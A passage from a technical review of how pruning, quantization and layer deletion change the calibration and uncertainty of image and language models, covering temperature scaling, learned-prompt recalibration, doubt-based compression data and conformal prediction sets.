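Prediction sets from two standard methods included the right answer 95% of the time overall, but they too were less reliable for atypical images. Setting thresholds by atypicality and confidence made them include the right answer more often for these images. It reduced the average set size from 21.3 categories to 15.6 with one method but increased it from 4.2 to 9.1 with the other.

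### Rare categories

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that networks trained on unbalanced data were more overconfident on images from rare categories. *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2021) describes such networks as overconfident in common categories. Both can be right, because a network may confidently label a rare animal as a common one.

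Grouping images by their true category can also make a calibrated network look faulty. Suppose a network sees 90 dogs and 10 wolves and answers "dog" every time with a confidence of 0.90. It is perfectly calibrated, but it appears underconfident by 10 points on dogs and overconfident by 90 points on wolves. A user sees only the network's answer, so grouping by answer is more useful. Grouping images by how atypical they are also avoids the problem, because it doesn't require the true label.

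Research on compression and rare categories mostly measures accuracy. *TARQ* (2026) reports that quantizing speech recognition models increased errors more on rare words (less than one occurrence per million words) than on common ones. Many quantization methods minimize average error on the compression data, and rare words contribute little to that average. If rare words make up 1% of the data and have the same error as other words, doubling their error raises the average by 1%. *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling* (2026) notes that few studies examine how low-bit quantization affects rare categories.

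Even less evidence is available for distillation. Islam and colleagues found that self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own predictions, was less effective for calibration when the training data were extremely unbalanced.

In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) measured both calibration and errors involving particular groups. Their ResNet-18 networks predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of the people in CelebA. At 99.5% sparsity, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 91.1% and average ECE fell from 0.054 to 0.013, but the share of outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 roughly doubled.

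Pruning beyond 95% also made some networks exaggerate links between attributes and groups. The unpruned network already did this to some extent. Among the people it predicted to have a double chin, the share of men was 5.3 percentage points higher than among those who actually had one. Average calibration can therefore improve while errors involving a group get worse. The average covers all attributes, so it doesn't show whether confidence was accurate for the rare ones. Iofinova and colleagues used only the unpruned network to identify the photographs most at risk, so engineers can check such photographs before pruning.

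### Distorted images

Heavy pruning can reduce accuracy much more on distorted images than on clean ones. In ImageNet experiments by Hooker and colleagues, 90% sparsity lowered accuracy by a relative 5% on clean images and 8% on images with altered brightness. On images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3%, a relative loss of 40%. Hooker and colleagues did not measure confidence, but the network became more overconfident on the noisy images unless its average confidence also fell by at least 17 points.

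By contrast, the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Mitra and colleagues pruned were no worse calibrated than the originals on distorted images. Their accuracy also held up, except in a ResNet-164 that had lost about 60% or more of its channels. Mitra and colleagues pruned no more than 70%, and at that level Hooker and colleagues' networks had lost only 10% of their accuracy on impulse noise, so the two results may describe the same pattern at different levels of pruning. Another possibility is that pruning harms ImageNet networks more because they have to distinguish 1,000 categories instead of ten.

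### Inputs that fit no category

Moderate pruning often helps a network give lower confidence to inputs that fit none of its categories. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen input from one of the network's categories gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen input from none of them.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on textures, house numbers, scenes and other unfamiliar images. Lottery tickets with about 90% sparsity raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.916 to 0.929. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, they reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 50% to 46%. The benefit grew and then shrank as sparsity increased, and removing weights at random made detection worse.

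Their explanation is that large networks learn too many weak features that familiar and unfamiliar images share. In a simplified two-answer model, one strong feature identifies familiar inputs, while $d$ weak features of strength $\eta$ appear in both kinds. The average size of the score and its spread are

$$\text{familiar: } 1+d\eta^2, \qquad \text{unfamiliar: } d\eta^2, \qquad \text{standard deviation: } \sqrt{1+d\eta^2}.$$

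With $\eta = 0.01$ and 1,000 weak features, familiar inputs score 1.1 on average and unfamiliar inputs score 0.1. With 50,000 weak features, the averages are 6 and 5, and the standard deviation is 2.4. The extra features raise accuracy on familiar inputs from 85% to 99%, but unfamiliar inputs now score almost as high as familiar ones. Removing some weak features can therefore improve detection of unfamiliar inputs while lowering accuracy only slightly.

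The gains may not carry over to larger tasks. On ImageNet, pruning combined with weight averaging raised AUROC by less than 0.01 when confidence was the score. *Embracing Unknown Step by Step* (2024) reports that sparse training with RigL and SET lowered AUROC for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues found a small improvement with RigL on the same architecture and CIFAR-10, so the result probably depends on details such as sparsity, training schedule and the choice of unfamiliar images. In *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that lottery tickets could match full networks on uncertainty at a suitable sparsity, but that uncertainty was among the properties most sensitive to the sparsity chosen.

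Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification*, found a similar benefit in text. They trained BERT to recognize what a user wants, such as reporting a lost bank card, and left a quarter of the intents out of training. To prune the model, they used training to identify which weights mattered for the task, removed the others, reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and trained them again. Across five ways of scoring unfamiliarity, pruning raised AUROC by 0.013 to 0.032 on banking requests and by 0.005 to 0.013 on programming questions. With RoBERTa, a related model, most differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

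Zhou and colleagues also offer a heuristic proof that the full network is more overconfident than its lottery ticket. They conclude that the full network gives an answer at least as much probability as the pruned one does. That cannot be strictly true for every answer, because each network's probabilities sum to one, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

Their complete method also uses a temperature above 1, which can improve detection of unfamiliar requests even without pruning. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar request both get a confidence of 0.67. The familiar one has one main alternative, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.01, while the unfamiliar one has two equal alternatives, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. At a temperature of 2, their confidences become 0.56 and 0.50, so a threshold can separate them.

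### Fields of knowledge

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* compares fields of knowledge instead of common and rare inputs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 trivia questions with 16-bit weights and with weights rounded to about 5 bits. Confidence was the average log probability of the tokens in each answer.

The experiment used AUROC and the M-ratio, a measure from psychology. The M-ratio divides meta-d′, which reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by d′, which is meant to reflect task performance. A ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as that performance would predict.

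| Field | Questions | AUROC, 16 → 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 → 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 847 | 0.680 → 0.710 | 1.54 → 0.61 |
| History | 956 | 0.672 → 0.669 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Geography | 581 | 0.668 → 0.629 | 0.80 → 1.21 |
| Science | 616 | 0.643 → 0.619 | 1.44 → 1.35 |

The fields' ranking by AUROC stayed the same, but their ranking by M-ratio changed, with arts falling from first to last. The paper attributes the new M-ratio ranking to uneven changes in d′, not to a change in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

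Even the changes in M-ratio may have little to do with quantization. Dividing by a small d′ makes the ratio unstable. In science at 5 bits, d′ was 0.365, and an estimate 0.1 lower would have raised the ratio from 1.35 to 1.86. The ranking also changed between two tests of the same model at 5 bits that used different questions. Science came last in the earlier test, with a ratio of 0.79, and first in the new one.

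The AUROC results are more reliable, but they cover one model and four fields, and each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.02. They provide little evidence that 5-bit quantization changes which fields have informative confidence. Neither measure compares the level of confidence with accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test calibration.

### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to have measured whether compression increases overconfidence on atypical inputs. Researchers have shown that uncompressed models are more overconfident on atypical inputs than on typical ones, and that compression can reduce accuracy more on rare words and distorted images. It is still an inference that compression reduces confidence on atypical inputs by less than it reduces accuracy. The closest test, on distorted CIFAR-10 images, found no extra miscalibration from pruning.

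Researchers could fill this gap with existing methods. They could group test images by atypicality and compare average confidence with accuracy in each group before and after compression. Using the original network's vectors to measure atypicality for both networks would keep the groups the same. Comparing only images on which the original network had similar confidence would help separate the effect of atypicality from the effect of low confidence.

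## Does recalibrating a compressed model restore reliable confidence?

Recalibration works well when compression has made all of a model's logits too large or too small by roughly the same factor. Rescaling them by one fitted number can then cut a very large ECE to a few hundredths. It can't restore answers that compression has changed, and it can't separate questions that get the same confidence but have different error rates.

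### Fitting a temperature

To fit a temperature, an engineer runs the compressed model on labeled questions that played no part in its training and stores the logits. A program then searches for the positive number $T$ that gives the lowest average log loss:

$$L(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\log\sum_j e^{z_{ij}/T} - \frac{z_{i,y_i}}{T}\Bigr)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the logit of answer $j$ to question $i$, and $y_i$ is the right answer. The loss is convex in $1/T$, so it has a single minimum and the search for it is quick.

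For any two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same question, the ratio of their probabilities after scaling is

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{(z_a-z_b)/T}.$$

This is above 1 whenever $z_a$ is larger than $z_b$, for every positive $T$, so changing the temperature never changes the order of the answers. As *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* points out, this means no temperature can restore the original answer when quantization has changed it.

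Temperature can still change which of two questions gets the higher confidence. Suppose one question has three options and the top logit leads each of the others by 0.2, while another has twelve options and a lead of 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the confidences are 0.38 and 0.13. At a temperature of 0.09, they become 0.82 and 0.96.

That reordering can save computation. Khan and Tiwari built a version of Laya that stops after 20 of its 28 layers if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise runs all 28. With unscaled confidence, it ran an average of 23.0 layers on familiar kinds of question. After they fitted a temperature, it ran 20.4, with about the same share of changed decisions. On a set of questions with 12 unfamiliar options, the average fell from 28.0 layers to 21.3. Unscaled confidence was probably too low on questions with many options to reach a threshold that suited questions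 with few.

### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose a compressed model answers two equally common kinds of two-option question and gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. It is right 95% of the time on one kind and 65% on the other, or 80% overall. A confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a margin of 2.20 between the two logits. Dividing by the fitted temperature of 1.58 reduces the margin to 1.39 and the confidence to 0.80.

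| | Before scaling | After scaling | With a temperature for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Easier group | 5 points underconfident | 15 points underconfident | Calibrated |
| Harder group | 25 points overconfident | 15 points overconfident | Calibrated |
| Log loss | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.423 |

After temperature scaling, the overall ECE is zero, but confidence is wrong by 15 points on every question. The average error across the two groups was also 15 points before scaling, so scaling only moved error from the harder group to the easier one. It achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement in log loss.

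No other formula based on the logits would do better, because both groups have the same logits. The engineer needs some other way to tell the groups apart, such as the subject of the question. Separate temperatures of 0.75 and 3.55 would then calibrate both.

Athmaram and colleagues found a similar conflict in a 3-bit Qwen3-4B, where different tokens needed different temperatures. A lower temperature usually brought the probabilities closer to the original model's when quantization had kept the top token. When quantization had changed it, a higher temperature usually helped, because it returned some probability to the original top token. Choosing the best sampling settings for each token removed 84% of the KL divergence that quantization had added, nearly all of it through temperature, but finding those settings required running the original model at every step. The experiment measured fidelity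 to the original model rather than calibration, so it shows that a single temperature is a compromise but not how much calibration suffers.

### Damage that a temperature can and cannot repair

If compression changes each original logit $z_k$ to $c\,z_k + e_k$, dividing by a temperature of $c$ gives $z_k + e_k/c$. This removes the common factor $c$ but not the leftover error. Temperature scaling should therefore work best when compression mostly scales the logits by a common factor.

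Khan and Tiwari's tests are consistent with this prediction. They fitted each temperature on eight of their nine sets of synthetic questions and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for every set. One version used labels, and the other, which used none, chose the temperature that brought the compressed model's probabilities closest to the original's.

| Change to Laya | Temperature fitted with labels | ECE before | ECE after, with labels | ECE after, matched to original |
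|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.059 | – | – |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 1.19 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 6 layers deleted | 0.24 | 0.392 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 8 layers deleted | 0.09 | 0.555 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| 12 layers deleted | 0.02 | 0.348 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Half of encoder weights set to zero | 0.70 | 0.098 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| A quarter of feed-forward units removed | 1.73 | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.132 |

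Deleting eight layers raised ECE the most, yet rescaling with a single temperature removed nearly all of the increase, because the deletion had changed only 2.4% of the decisions. Removing a quarter of the feed-forward units, which sit between the attention layers, raised ECE far less, but it changed 35% of the decisions, and temperature scaling barely helped. Deleting 12 layers changed about 41% of them. ECE before recalibration was therefore a poor predictor of how much temperature scaling would help.

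The same limit appeared earlier in image classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, Kuang and Wong (2023) trained ShuffleNetV2, GhostNet-VGG and MobileOne, three small architectures suited to phones and similar devices, on CIFAR-100 and on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal cancer tissue images in nine categories. They quantized each network to 8-bit weights and activations, to 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, and to 4 bits for both, using 1,024 training images as compression data.

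ECE and the error rate rose together as precision fell, and 4-bit activations did the most harm. GhostNet-VGG degraded least. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling left most of the networks well calibrated, but it failed on MobileOne with 4-bit weights. On the tissue images, every network with 4-bit weights and activations performed very badly, and large gaps between confidence and accuracy remained after scaling.

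MobileOne was the best calibrated of the three on CIFAR-100 at full precision. Kuang and Wong connect its failure to depthwise-separable convolutions, which reduce computation by having some filters process a single channel each. Earlier research found that rounding errors build up more in networks of this kind. ShuffleNetV2 uses the same design and also did worse at low precision. Rescaling can't undo rounding errors that are larger than the original differences between logits.

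Yet this doesn't fully explain the large gaps that remained. As the temperature rises, average confidence on 100 categories falls smoothly toward 0.01, so some temperature can always match it to any accuracy above 1%. If the fitted temperature didn't do so, either log loss was lowest at a different temperature or the search stopped too soon. If the averages did match, different images must have needed different corrections. Kuang and Wong don't report the fitted temperatures, which would help decide between these explanations. Matching the averages would not have made such an inaccurate network useful.

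The result also seems to support Xia and colleagues' argument that well-calibrated networks lose more when quantized. But MobileOne differs from GhostNet-VGG in both architecture and calibration, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Recalibrating with a learned prompt

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, tried a more powerful correction on language models. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and with the bitsandbytes library. They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

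They measured confidence in two ways. In one, they showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In the other, they showed the model its answer with some alternatives and asked it to state its confidence. Each model judged the other models' answers as well as its own.

Their correction uses a soft prompt, a series of vectors placed before the user's text. These vectors have the same form as the ones the model uses for words, but training can give them values that match no real word. The method has four steps:

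1. Collect up to 4,000 questions from each dataset, with the right answers, the model's own answers and labels saying whether those answers were correct.
2. Create 256 vectors from a written instruction to read the question carefully and answer accurately.
3. Freeze the quantized model, feed it the vectors followed by a training example, and compute the log loss on the target text.
4. Adjust only the vectors to reduce the loss, and repeat for 50 passes through the data.

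In 38 of 48 comparisons, a quantized model had lower calibration error after training than before. Twenty-four of the comparisons use the Brier score, which fell in 19 of them, by up to 53%. The other 24 use a new measure, the upper bound calibration error, which is the average distance between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

That measure rewards extreme confidence. If a model is right 80% of the time, reporting 1.0 on every answer scores 0.20, while reporting the calibrated value of 0.80 gets a worse score of 0.32. Training increased this error by 40% to 53% in all four tests of Qwen's yes-or-no confidence, but the Brier score changed much less and improved in two tests. The Brier results are therefore better evidence, although they mix calibration with discrimination.

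Zhong and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones on Mistral and ARC-Challenge. One of these, isotonic regression, maps old confidence to new confidence using a curve that never slopes downward. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Correction | GPTQ, yes or no | GPTQ, stated | bitsandbytes, yes or no | bitsandbytes, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
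| Isotonic regression | 0.261 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.248 |
| Soft prompt | 0.181 | 0.244 | 0.176 | 0.286 |

The soft prompt did much better on yes-or-no confidence. On stated confidence, it did slightly better in one case and worse in the other, although the paper says it did better on every metric.

The temperature baseline was also very weak. A confidence of 0.5 on every answer always gives a Brier score of 0.25, so scaling had probably pushed nearly all the values to about 0.5. When the only options are "yes" and "no", a temperature can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a model always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and is right 30% of the time, scaling can at best bring the probability close to 0.5, for a Brier score of about 0.25. The correct value of 0.3 would score 0.21. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant to the logit and can reach 0.3, so it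 would have been a fairer baseline for this kind of confidence.

A soft prompt can also change the model's answers. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 55.5% to 71.7% with bitsandbytes but fell from 45.5% to 44.8% with GPTQ. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, which was not part of the training data, fell from 66.7% to 64.9%. The prompts evidently gave the models some information about the two training datasets. Zhong and colleagues don't report calibration for full-precision models given the same training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from repairing the effects of quantization.

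### Reusing the original model's temperature

Laya comes with a temperature for each type of question, which its training program fits before any compression. The compressed model's ECE before refitting therefore shows what happens when an engineer keeps the old temperatures. Rounding the weights to 8 or 6 bits raised ECE by only about 0.001, so the old temperatures still worked, but they failed completely after removing six layers. A quick test on labeled questions would have revealed the failure.

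Sampling settings may also need to change. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 for both the full-precision and quantized versions of Qwen3. At that temperature, with the recommended cutoff for excluding unlikely tokens, Athmaram and colleagues' 3-bit Qwen3-4B solved 24% of the problems in a mathematics test. It solved 51% when they used the temperature and cutoff that best matched the original model's probabilities. Temperature affects accuracy here because the model draws each token at random, and a different draw can lead to a different solution. Much of the gain came because fewer responses repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

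A higher temperature of 1.01 gave the best match, which is surprising because quantization had already spread out the probabilities. It worked best because changed top tokens accounted for most of the divergence. The best temperature also varied with the model and the quantization method, so engineers can't apply a fixed adjustment.

The logit scale of image-and-text models and the thresholds behind prediction sets may need refitting for the same reason. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) reports a test in which sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so only 64% of the time when the thresholds had been set using other combinations of precision and temperature.

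### How many labeled examples refitting needs

Khan and Tiwari suggest that a few hundred labeled items could be enough to correct Laya's confidence, but they did not test different amounts. A simple calculation supports their estimate. Fitting a temperature roughly matches average confidence to the accuracy on the labeled sample, and that accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

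where $a$ is the true accuracy and $n$ is the number of examples. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the error is 4 points with 100 examples, 2 points with 400 and 1 point with 1,600. A few hundred labels are plenty to correct overconfidence of 20 points but too few to correct an error of 1 point.

These numbers apply to a single temperature, so an engineer who wants separate temperatures for two groups needs that many examples from each. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, note that isotonic regression and binning methods usually need more data than temperature scaling.

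Matching the compressed model's confidence to the original's requires no labels. For Laya with up to ten layers deleted, this gave an ECE within 0.013 of the labeled version. But it targets the original's confidence even when that confidence is wrong. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, the original Laya was 20 points overconfident. Deleting six layers happened to reduce its ECE there from 0.200 to 0.075, and matching the original then raised it to 0.113.

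### Temperatures on unusual inputs

A temperature fitted on ordinary questions may not suit others. With six layers deleted and a temperature fitted with labels, Laya's ECE was 0.028 across all the synthetic questions. But on the set with 12 unfamiliar options, it was 0.148, about twice the original model's 0.075. Matching the original model on the other sets instead gave an ECE of 0.071 on the 12-option set.

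The public benchmark questions were further from Laya's training data. The original model answered 37% of them correctly, compared with 88% of familiar questions. After temperature fitting on the synthetic questions, the 4-bit version had an ECE of 0.142 on the benchmark questions, five times its ECE on the synthetic ones.

Whether refitting the temperature helped on the benchmarks depended mostly on whether it lowered or raised confidence. ECE fell in all four compressed versions with a fitted temperature above 1, which lowers confidence, and rose in six of the seven with a fitted temperature below 1, which raises it. The exception was the version with eight layers deleted, which was probably underconfident on the benchmarks before scaling.

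This happened because the temperatures were fitted on labeled questions that were easy for Laya. They produced high confidence, which suited those questions but was too high for harder ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that atypical inputs also need higher temperatures in uncompressed models, which suggests that this problem is not specific to compression. A team that expects unusual inputs should label some of them and check the refitted model's confidence on those separately.

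### Low error before and after recalibration

The model with the lowest ECE before recalibration does not always have the lowest ECE afterward. Wang and Zhang showed this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger weight decay lowered ECE at first but kept raising ECE after temperature scaling. Choosing the network with the lowest initial ECE would therefore have been a mistake for anyone who planned to use temperature scaling.

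Wang and Zhang's paper describes the cause as "over-compressed representations", meaning that the features a network computes lose information about the image as they pass through its layers. The networks themselves were not smaller. Wang and Zhang trained a simple classifier on the features from each layer and applied temperature scaling to each classifier. The ECE that remained after scaling fell through the lower layers and then rose sharply in the last few, which added little accuracy. These experiments didn't test whether pruning or quantization has a similar effect on features.

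The distinction between the two kinds of error applies to smaller models too. Before recalibration, Laya with seven layers deleted had an ECE of 0.520, nine times the original's 0.058. Khan and Tiwari applied isotonic regression to both models, fitting each curve on four-fifths of the questions and testing it on the rest. The shortened model's ECE fell to 0.009 and the original's to 0.022. An engineer who compared the models only before recalibration would have rejected the shortened one, even though its confidence was easy to repair.

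Distilled models need the same check. Wang and Zhang cite earlier studies in which label smoothing and self-distillation improved calibration during training, but ordinary training followed by temperature scaling could work as well or better. A student with a low ECE may therefore have no advantage over an initially overconfident network after that network is temperature-scaled.

A comparison between two models is misleading if only one has been recalibrated, as when Bouguerra and colleagues refitted the logit scale of only their quantized models. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection*, the researchers fitted a temperature for each quantized model but not for the original models. This changed one 4-bit method's average ECE on six sets of questions from 0.015 above the original models' to 0.048 below it. The researchers also appear to have fitted the temperatures on the test questions.

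## Can a model be compressed so that its uncertainty is preserved?

Compression can preserve a model's uncertainty to some extent. Two methods from August 2026 preserve more of it than standard compression does. One changes the data used for quantization, and the other changes which weights pruning removes. But their tests don't show that either method improves calibration, and simpler methods achieved most of the same gains.

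A compressed model can match the original's accuracy and still behave differently. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on a single test. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those. *Reliability-Preserving Compression for Deployable Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) argues that compressing a network that labels every pixel of a scan should also preserve its calibration and its map of which pixels are uncertain.

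Lei and colleagues tried to improve calibration by changing how a sparse network is trained. The two newer methods work on a finished model without retraining it.

### Compression data made of doubtful questions

GPTQ uses its compression data to decide how to round the weights, so it reproduces the original model best on inputs that resemble that data. Engineers usually supply ordinary text from the web or an encyclopedia. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues propose Doubt-Preserving Quantization, which replaces most of that text with questions the original model is unsure about. Small errors are most likely to swap the top two answers on these questions, because the model gives both answers nearly equal probability.

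If the original model's two highest probabilities for question $x$ are $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$, the doubt score is

$$b(x) = 1 - \bigl(p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)\bigr).$$

Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a doubt score of 0.98, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The score doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a question that the model gets wrong with near certainty has a low score.

The researchers scored 1,024 candidate questions, half of them science questions and half from SQuAD2, where the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The main recipe uses 128 examples: 96 of the most doubtful questions, each followed by the original model's top answer or answers, and 32 examples of encyclopedia text or randomly chosen questions. GPTQ then runs as usual, so the finished model is no larger or slower than any other GPTQ model.

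### Why one mixture may not suit every use

Yang and colleagues argue that the best mixture depends on how people will use the model. Let $r$ be the share of doubtful questions in the compression data and $\theta$ their share among the questions the model will face. If doubtful questions and ordinary text don't overlap, the total variation between the two mixtures is $|\theta - r|$. For any measure of damage that runs from 0 to 1,

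$$\bigl|\text{average damage in use} - \text{average damage on compression data}\bigr| \le |\theta - r|.$$

The limit is tightest when $r = \theta$, so two uses with different values of $\theta$ call for different mixtures.

This is a weak argument for any particular recipe. If $r$ is 0.75 and $\theta$ is 0.25, the two averages can differ by up to 0.5, but they may also be equal. The inequality limits only the difference between them, so a matched mixture could still do more damage in use than an unmatched one. Yang and colleagues treat the result as a design principle and don't expect it to predict the best ratio.

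Their experiments don't show a smooth effect of the ratio either. On the answerable-or-not questions from SQuAD2, they measured how often each quantized model gave the same answer as its original.

| Share of doubtful questions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.808 |

Of the five ratios, only 75% stands out. The benefit there could be real, but the researchers built each set of compression data with a single random seed. Singh found that redrawing the compression data often reversed the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ, so this experiment also needs repeating with several draws.

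### Agreement on answerable questions

The full test covered eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine benchmarks and 22 ways of quantizing the models or correcting them afterward. On the answerable-or-not questions, the main recipe had the highest agreement with the original models. The table also gives the average change in the share of questions that a model classified as answerable.

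| Compression data for 4-bit GPTQ | Agreement with the original | Change in share called answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia text | 0.745 | 22.7 points |
| Randomly chosen questions | 0.827 | 13.5 points |
| 75% doubtful questions | 0.850 | 10.0 points |

Agreement rose by 10.5 points from the first row to the last. Replacing encyclopedia text with randomly chosen questions accounted for 8.2 of those points and did not require measuring uncertainty.

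Llama-3.2-1B also distorts these averages. Without it, the main recipe's agreement was 0.936, which means that the quantized Llama-3.2-1B agreed with its original on only about 24% of the questions. Among the other seven models, the main recipe beat another mixture of doubtful and ordinary examples by just 0.3 points. Its advantage over encyclopedia text is more certain, because even if Llama-3.2-1B had agreed with its original on no questions when quantized with that text, the other seven models could have averaged at most 0.851, compared with 0.936 for the main recipe.

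On six broader multiple-choice benchmarks, the main recipe had lower agreement (0.818) than randomly chosen questions (0.836). How unsure the original model was about the questions seemed to matter little there, since a recipe with 50% doubtful questions reached 0.832 and one built from questions on which the original was especially sure reached 0.833. NF4, a 4-bit rounding method that needs no compression data, had the highest agreement, 0.864.

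### Closer to the original but no better calibrated

The main doubt-based recipe raised ECE in 62.5% of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, within the 58% to 67% range for standard 4-bit methods. GPTQ with encyclopedia text raised it in 58.3%. But the doubt-based recipe kept confidence closer to the original model's, reducing the average shift from 0.058 to 0.036.

These results are compatible because Yang and colleagues designed the method to copy the original models faithfully. Those models were overconfident, so a faithful copy would be too. They report accuracy and confidence on right and wrong answers, which together give average confidence. The figures below are for the six broader benchmarks. The last two columns are approximate because they combine averages over many models and tests.

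| Version | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | 84.2% | 70.7% | 80.5% | 8.2 points |
| GPTQ, 75% doubtful questions | 68.9% | 81.3% | 69.3% | 77.6% | 8.7 points |
| GPTQ, random questions | 68.8% | 80.6% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 7.9 points |
| NF4 | 69.5% | 83.5% | 71.0% | 79.7% | 10.2 points |

All three quantized versions lost about 3 points of accuracy. With GPTQ, confidence fell by a similar amount, so overconfidence hardly changed. NF4 preserved the original model's confidence best, which made it the most overconfident because it was less accurate than the original.

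The advantage of doubtful questions also nearly disappeared with AWQ. On the answerable-or-not questions, AWQ with encyclopedia text had an agreement of 0.848, almost the same as GPTQ with the doubt-based recipe. Switching AWQ to that recipe raised agreement only to 0.855, while accuracy fell from 64.7% to 63.0% and ECE rose from 0.212 to 0.250. Doubtful questions helped AWQ on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, but encyclopedia text did better on every reported measure on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. An engineer would have to compare recipes again for each quantizer and application.

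### Correcting the scores after quantization

Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the quantized models' scores. Unlike a temperature, the more flexible methods they tested can change the order of the answers. Vector scaling, for example, gives each answer option its own multiplier $w_k$ and constant $b_k$:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{w_k z_k + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j z_j + b_j}}.$$

The table gives averages over quantized models on the six broader benchmarks. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two models' probabilities from their midpoint.

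| Correction | Accuracy | Agreement with the original | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.825 | 0.032 |
| Adaptive temperature | 0.683 | 0.825 | 0.045 |
| Constant for each option | 0.699 | 0.815 | 0.033 |
| Vector scaling | 0.703 | 0.777 | 0.052 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.699 | 0.771 | 0.056 |

Vector scaling raised accuracy by 2 points but lowered agreement by nearly 5. On the other three benchmarks, it raised accuracy from 62.0% to 79.9%, well above the original models' 64.8%. It must therefore have learned something from the labeled questions that the original models lacked, beyond repairing the damage from rounding.

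Fidelity to the original model sometimes conflicts with accuracy. Suppose the original gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the quantized model gives them 0.45 and 0.55, and the second answer is right. A correction that restored the original probabilities would make the quantized model choose the wrong answer.

For calibration, the choice of compression data may matter less than fitting a temperature. On the six broader benchmarks, fitting a temperature lowered the average ECE of each of four quantized versions by about 0.06. Their averages differed by at most 0.013 before fitting and 0.008 afterward.

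### Lists that contain the right answer

Instead of trusting one probability, a system can return a prediction set. Split conformal prediction builds these lists of answers so that they contain the right one at a chosen rate, whatever the quality of the model's probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure:

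1. Run the finished model on $n$ new labeled questions. Give each right answer a score that is high when the model gave it a low probability, such as $s(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$.
2. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new question, list every answer whose score is at or below the threshold:

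$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}\,\}.$$

With 1,024 labeled questions and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 923. If the 923rd score is 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10, each list contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.10.

The share of lists that contain the right answer is called coverage, and the procedure guarantees that

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

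The proof depends only on ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the labeled ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,025 positions when all the scores are sorted together, so it has a 90.05% chance of being in the first 923.

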